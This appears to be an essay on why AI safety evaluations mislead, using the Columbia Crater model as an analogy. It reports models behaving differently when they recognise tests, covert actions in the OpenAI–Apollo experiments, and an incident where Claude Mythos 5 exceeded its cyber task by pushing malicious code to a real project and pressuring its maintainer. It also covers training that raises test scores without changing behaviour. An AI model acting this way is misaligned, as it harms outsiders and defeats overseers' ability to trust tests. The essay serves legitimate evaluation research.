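Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. It exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of up to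 20.

Testers still had a practical substitute for an upper bound as long as there were plenty of tasks that no model could do. If a model failed nearly all the long tasks despite serious effort by its testers, they could reasonably think it could not yet do a dangerous job of similar length. By early 2026, tasks that no model could do were scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), by a forecaster at METR, described METR's suite as nearly saturated and gave the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The same model had reached the top of the tests Anthropic used to rule out the next danger level for AI research, so the company fell back on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague.

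This led to an argument that benchmarks able to show an upper bound on a model's abilities are running out. On that view, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the newest models. Barnett and Thiergart held that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence of safety. The argument about benchmarks running out goes further, because there may soon be few tests that models fail.

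Other evidence weakens, or at least narrows, the claim. Barnett and Thiergart allowed that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse, because evaluators need only be better than potential attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. They doubted that current testing met this condition, especially when the attackers are states. Models also still clearly fail some tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

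Benchmarks can also overstate how well models perform at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The ratio should not be used as a correction factor, because the two measures use different tasks and some internal requests may be impossible for anyone. But such a large gap is hard to explain by differences in definition alone.

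Nobody can safely discount an alarming benchmark score until they know which way the test errs in the situation they care about. A test that overstates a model's ability on ordinary office and research tasks is no evidence about what a determined attacker could do with a better scaffold, and the GPT-4 Turbo case shows an error in the opposite direction. Assuming that a model is less dangerous than its scores suggest, because it does worse at real work than in tests, repeats the Debris Assessment Team's reasoning about Crater.

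### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model's work can also go beyond what a test covered without the tasks getting longer or harder. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only about 86 percent of the time. Someone who had seen only the single-try score might expect much steadier performance.

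If the model instead fails the same 3 percent of questions every time, repeating them doesn't change the result. Real models show both patterns, and an average success rate doesn't distinguish between them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

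Evaluators need to know a model's best performance for some decisions and its worst for others. The best performance matters for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because a single success in many attempts could be enough to cause harm. A company that uses a model to screen out dangerous requests needs to know the model's worst performance, because its worst answers let those requests through.

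### Adding harder tasks before release

AI evaluators have one large advantage over the engineers who ran Crater in January 2003, when *Columbia* was already in orbit. Evaluators can often extend the range of their tests before a model is released. A developer can hold the model back, test it again with better tools, and write longer tasks if it passes the existing ones.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is longer than any task in METR's earlier suite, so METR needed the new tasks to measure this ability.

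Long tasks are expensive, however. To have two people complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator must pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if some people fail. The evaluator can instead estimate the human times, as METR did for most of its longest tasks in January, but then the new part of the range depends on guesses about difficulty.

Models are also improving quickly. Faisal gives the current doubling time of the horizon as 3.6 months. At that rate, if a suite's longest tasks were ten times the leading model's horizon, the horizon would reach them in about a year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after its predecessor, which is little time to design tasks, recruit people to do them and check the scoring.

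Real work can differ from a test in more than length. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, prior context and results that no program can score. Longer tasks of the same kind do not cover those differences, just as engineers would have learned little about the RCC by firing a bigger block of foam at a tile. METR's newer tasks require judgement, but people have to grade them, which is slow and open to dispute.

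METR is also trying methods that do not need a longer list of tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a program run faster with help from one of two models. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they reached it 1.8 times as fast. The method can compare two models that are both too capable for a benchmark to measure, though the pilot covered only one task.

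Another approach is to examine a company's internal evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much its models were speeding up its own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outside readers therefore cannot check how far the evidence supports the conclusions.

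## AI behaviour tests and where the comparison with Crater fails, 2025 to 2026

The largest difference between Crater and an AI safety evaluation is that an AI model can often recognise a test and may behave differently as a result, while foam hits a tile the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. It matters most for behaviour evaluations, since a model that misbehaves in ordinary use could pass by behaving well whenever it detects a likely test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2025 that finding out whether models will misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what they can do.

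### How often models notice, and what changes when they do

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collected published figures on how often models recognise tests. In one behaviour evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned in about 9 percent of transcripts that it might be in a test. Anthropic has also looked for recognition in models' internal activity, where a model may register a test without mentioning it. It found signs of recognition on about 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1 percent. These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be subtracted, but they suggest that counting only what models write misses many cases of recognition.

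A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. The best evidence that noticing a test does change behaviour comes from experiments published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The two companies trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

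The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less common when they introduced it. Awareness of being tested was therefore one cause of the good results, and the fall to 0.4 percent can't be taken as the fall that users would see. The true rate in use also can't be determined from this experiment because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, a test differs from real work in many other ways even when the model doesn't think about tests.

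Some older evidence points the other way. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged that the evidence leaned slightly against "situational awareness", a broader ability that includes a model's knowledge of itself. They warned that this judgement was very sensitive to how they scored the studies. The models are also now more than a year old.

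One response is to make tests that models cannot recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test runs that models could not reliably tell apart from records of real use. But the same month, UK AISI described an AI agent that it had put in a sealed test environment, with steps taken to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The institute also found that two new Anthropic models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew about the test.

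### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

On July 28, 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation of cyber skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that testers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

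In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers still did not know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

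In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the evaluation in simulated copies, changing the situation and comparing models. They also asked the models separately what the evaluation allowed. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

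The attack rate did vary by model. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower rate. In separate simulations in September, however, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

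The replays were themselves simulations, and a model told that its target was real may not have believed it. The unchanged attack rate therefore does not prove that Mythos 5 was indifferent to real harm. But the original incident involved real people, and the model attacked there too. A model that attacks whenever it believes that nobody involved is real is dangerous, because it can be mistaken or misinformed. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

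Asking a model whether an action would be harmful is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. When predicting real-world behaviour from tests, evaluators should also treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, "it knew it was a test" could become a standing excuse for dismissing bad results, as "Crater overpredicts" was for the Debris Assessment Team.

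Evaluators also need to read the log of a run, as well as its final score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that a model may pass a safety check because it is well behaved or because it reasoned about how to deceive the evaluators. Evaluators can sometimes tell which from the log. This is harder when, as with Mythos 5, the reasons a model writes down do not justify what it does.

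### Training that raises the score and little else

AI developers can train a model on situations that resemble a test, which may improve its test results without much changing how it behaves elsewhere. The comparison with Crater fails here, because more foam tests could not have made a shuttle tile tougher.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 responses in which an AI resisted temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training it on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1 percent.

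However, training on lookalike cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

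The researchers got better results by training on conversations they wrote in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This training matched the best result on the original test with about 28 times less text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. A rising score can therefore reflect a real improvement, but the evidence for this is much stronger when the training looked nothing like the test.

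Training can therefore change what a score measures. The rate at which a model resorts to blackmail in a fictional office is some evidence of how it handles temptation in general, but after the model has been trained on thousands of similar scenarios, the rate mainly shows how it handles that kind of scenario. Crater could not fail in this way, because refitting the formula to match Boeing's small-foam tests more closely would not have changed the strength of the tiles.

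### Three conditions for trusting a test

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out what has to be true before anyone can infer a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test:

- The test has enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.
- The test's inputs represent the ones the model will meet in use.
- The result holds beyond the particular cases in the test, so that passing shows more than having learned to pass.

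The July incident meets them to different degrees. The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 10 and 36 percent, which is enough to show that the behaviour was not a freak event. This calculation is an illustration, not UK AISI's. If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because a true rate of almost 7 percent would still have been plausible.

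The second condition is not met if the aim is to predict ordinary use. Few customers ask a model to break into a network, and the testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic's generally released models have. The 21 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. It does show, without extrapolation, that the behaviour is possible.

The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, so the behaviour was not unique to Mythos 5. Newer Claude models did better, but those results come from replays of one scenario, and Kutasov and colleagues showed that a good result on familiar cases can mean little. Tests in quite different settings would be more convincing.

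Kaur's arithmetic also shows that rarer harms take more prompts to detect. If a model does something harmful with probability `p` on each try, the chance that it does nothing harmful in `n` independent tries is `(1 − p)^n`. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries would have only a 0.5 percent chance of passing all of them. A model that does so once in 1,000 tries would have a 59 percent chance, and it would take about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5 percent.

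Adding more prompts helps only with the first condition. If the harmful behaviour occurs in situations that the test almost never includes, a clean result sets no upper limit on how often it will happen in use. Similarly, firing another thousand one-inch cubes at tiles would not have shown Boeing what a 1,200-cubic-inch block would do.

### Stating what a result covers

METR publishes the limit of its test suite alongside its estimates, and NASA now requires a warning when engineers use a model outside its validated range. Several researchers have proposed similar rules for AI tests.

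Vishwarupe and colleagues begin with the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, which they call the evaluation differential:

`evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use`

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 percent. If other evidence puts the differential at minus 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent and the claim is false, even though the test result appeared to support it.

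An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in settings that look like tests than in realistic ones. A model that misbehaves half the time in both settings would score 50 percent over an equal mix of them. So would a model that never misbehaves in the test-like settings and always does in the realistic ones.

Their proposed audit, TRACE, therefore runs the same model on matched tasks in both kinds of setting. The auditor removes suspected clues one at a time to see which change the behaviour, then prints the developer's original claim next to a narrower one that the evidence supports. For the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, the narrower claim is that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, and that its effect in real use is not yet established. The audit needs settings that pass for real use, which evaluators have trouble building. If an auditor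 cannot build a defensible one, TRACE classes the gap as undetermined and treats the claim as weakened.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that many published scores lack the details needed to interpret them. Each card combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. The researchers applied the format to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. A card can show that information is missing but cannot supply it, and filling in the fields is voluntary.

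The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in principle. It asks for evaluations with external validity, meaning that their results also hold for the model's behaviour outside the test. Uuk and colleagues rated none of their 19 studies high on external validity. They thought a high rating might be impossible to reach responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape human control would risk letting it escape.

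Stating a limit also leaves open what should happen next. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. They would require institutions to specify in advance what they will do if the evidence does not support a claim. An institution might have to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. NASA's standard has no such rule, and a similar one for AI safety tests would attach consequences to a stated limit.

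### Error records and alarms

Crater's users knew which way the formula erred within its range, an advantage many AI evaluators lack. Many behaviour tests have no error record, because nobody has an independent measurement of how inclined a model is to deceive.

The nearest substitute is what Kaur calls a positive control, a model already known to have the problem. Evaluators run their test on it to see how often the test catches the problem. They also need to know how often the test wrongly flags an acceptable model. If a test catches 90 percent of bad models and flags 10 percent of good ones, a single clean result cuts the odds that a model is bad by a factor of nine. If it catches the same share of bad models but flags 85 percent of good ones, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a reported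 rate may be too high for the model under test if that model is better than the reference model at recognizing tests.

Another difference is that Crater gave an alarming result, which people explained away, whereas the more common worry with AI tests is that a model will pass and then cause harm. An evaluator who guards only against misleading passes could still repeat the Crater mistake by finding reasons to ignore a bad result.

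People do sometimes act on bad results. After the July incident, open internet access stopped being standard in UK AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic. UK AISI also reported extensive work on containing and monitoring the models it tests. These changes make the tests safer to run, but they do not show that a developer would hold back a model that did badly in one.

### Watching a model in use

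AI developers can also get the kind of direct observation that *Columbia*'s engineers asked for and never received. A company can release a model to a few users, monitor what it does and widen access if nothing goes wrong. For those users and tasks, the company can see how the model behaves in real use instead of guessing from tests. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, OpenAI committed to tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and released six reports covering the previous six months.

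A small pilot release can miss rare harms, just as a small test can. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks on average, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't happen in a pilot of 1,000 tasks. Some harms also take time to appear, and a model that can recognise a test might learn to recognise a pilot.

Monitoring helps most when harm shows early and people can undo it. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases of lost control, people might be unable to detect what had happened, find its cause or recover from it. In July, even though UK AISI was running the test itself, its security team noticed the unusual data transfers only after agents had begun acting against outsiders.
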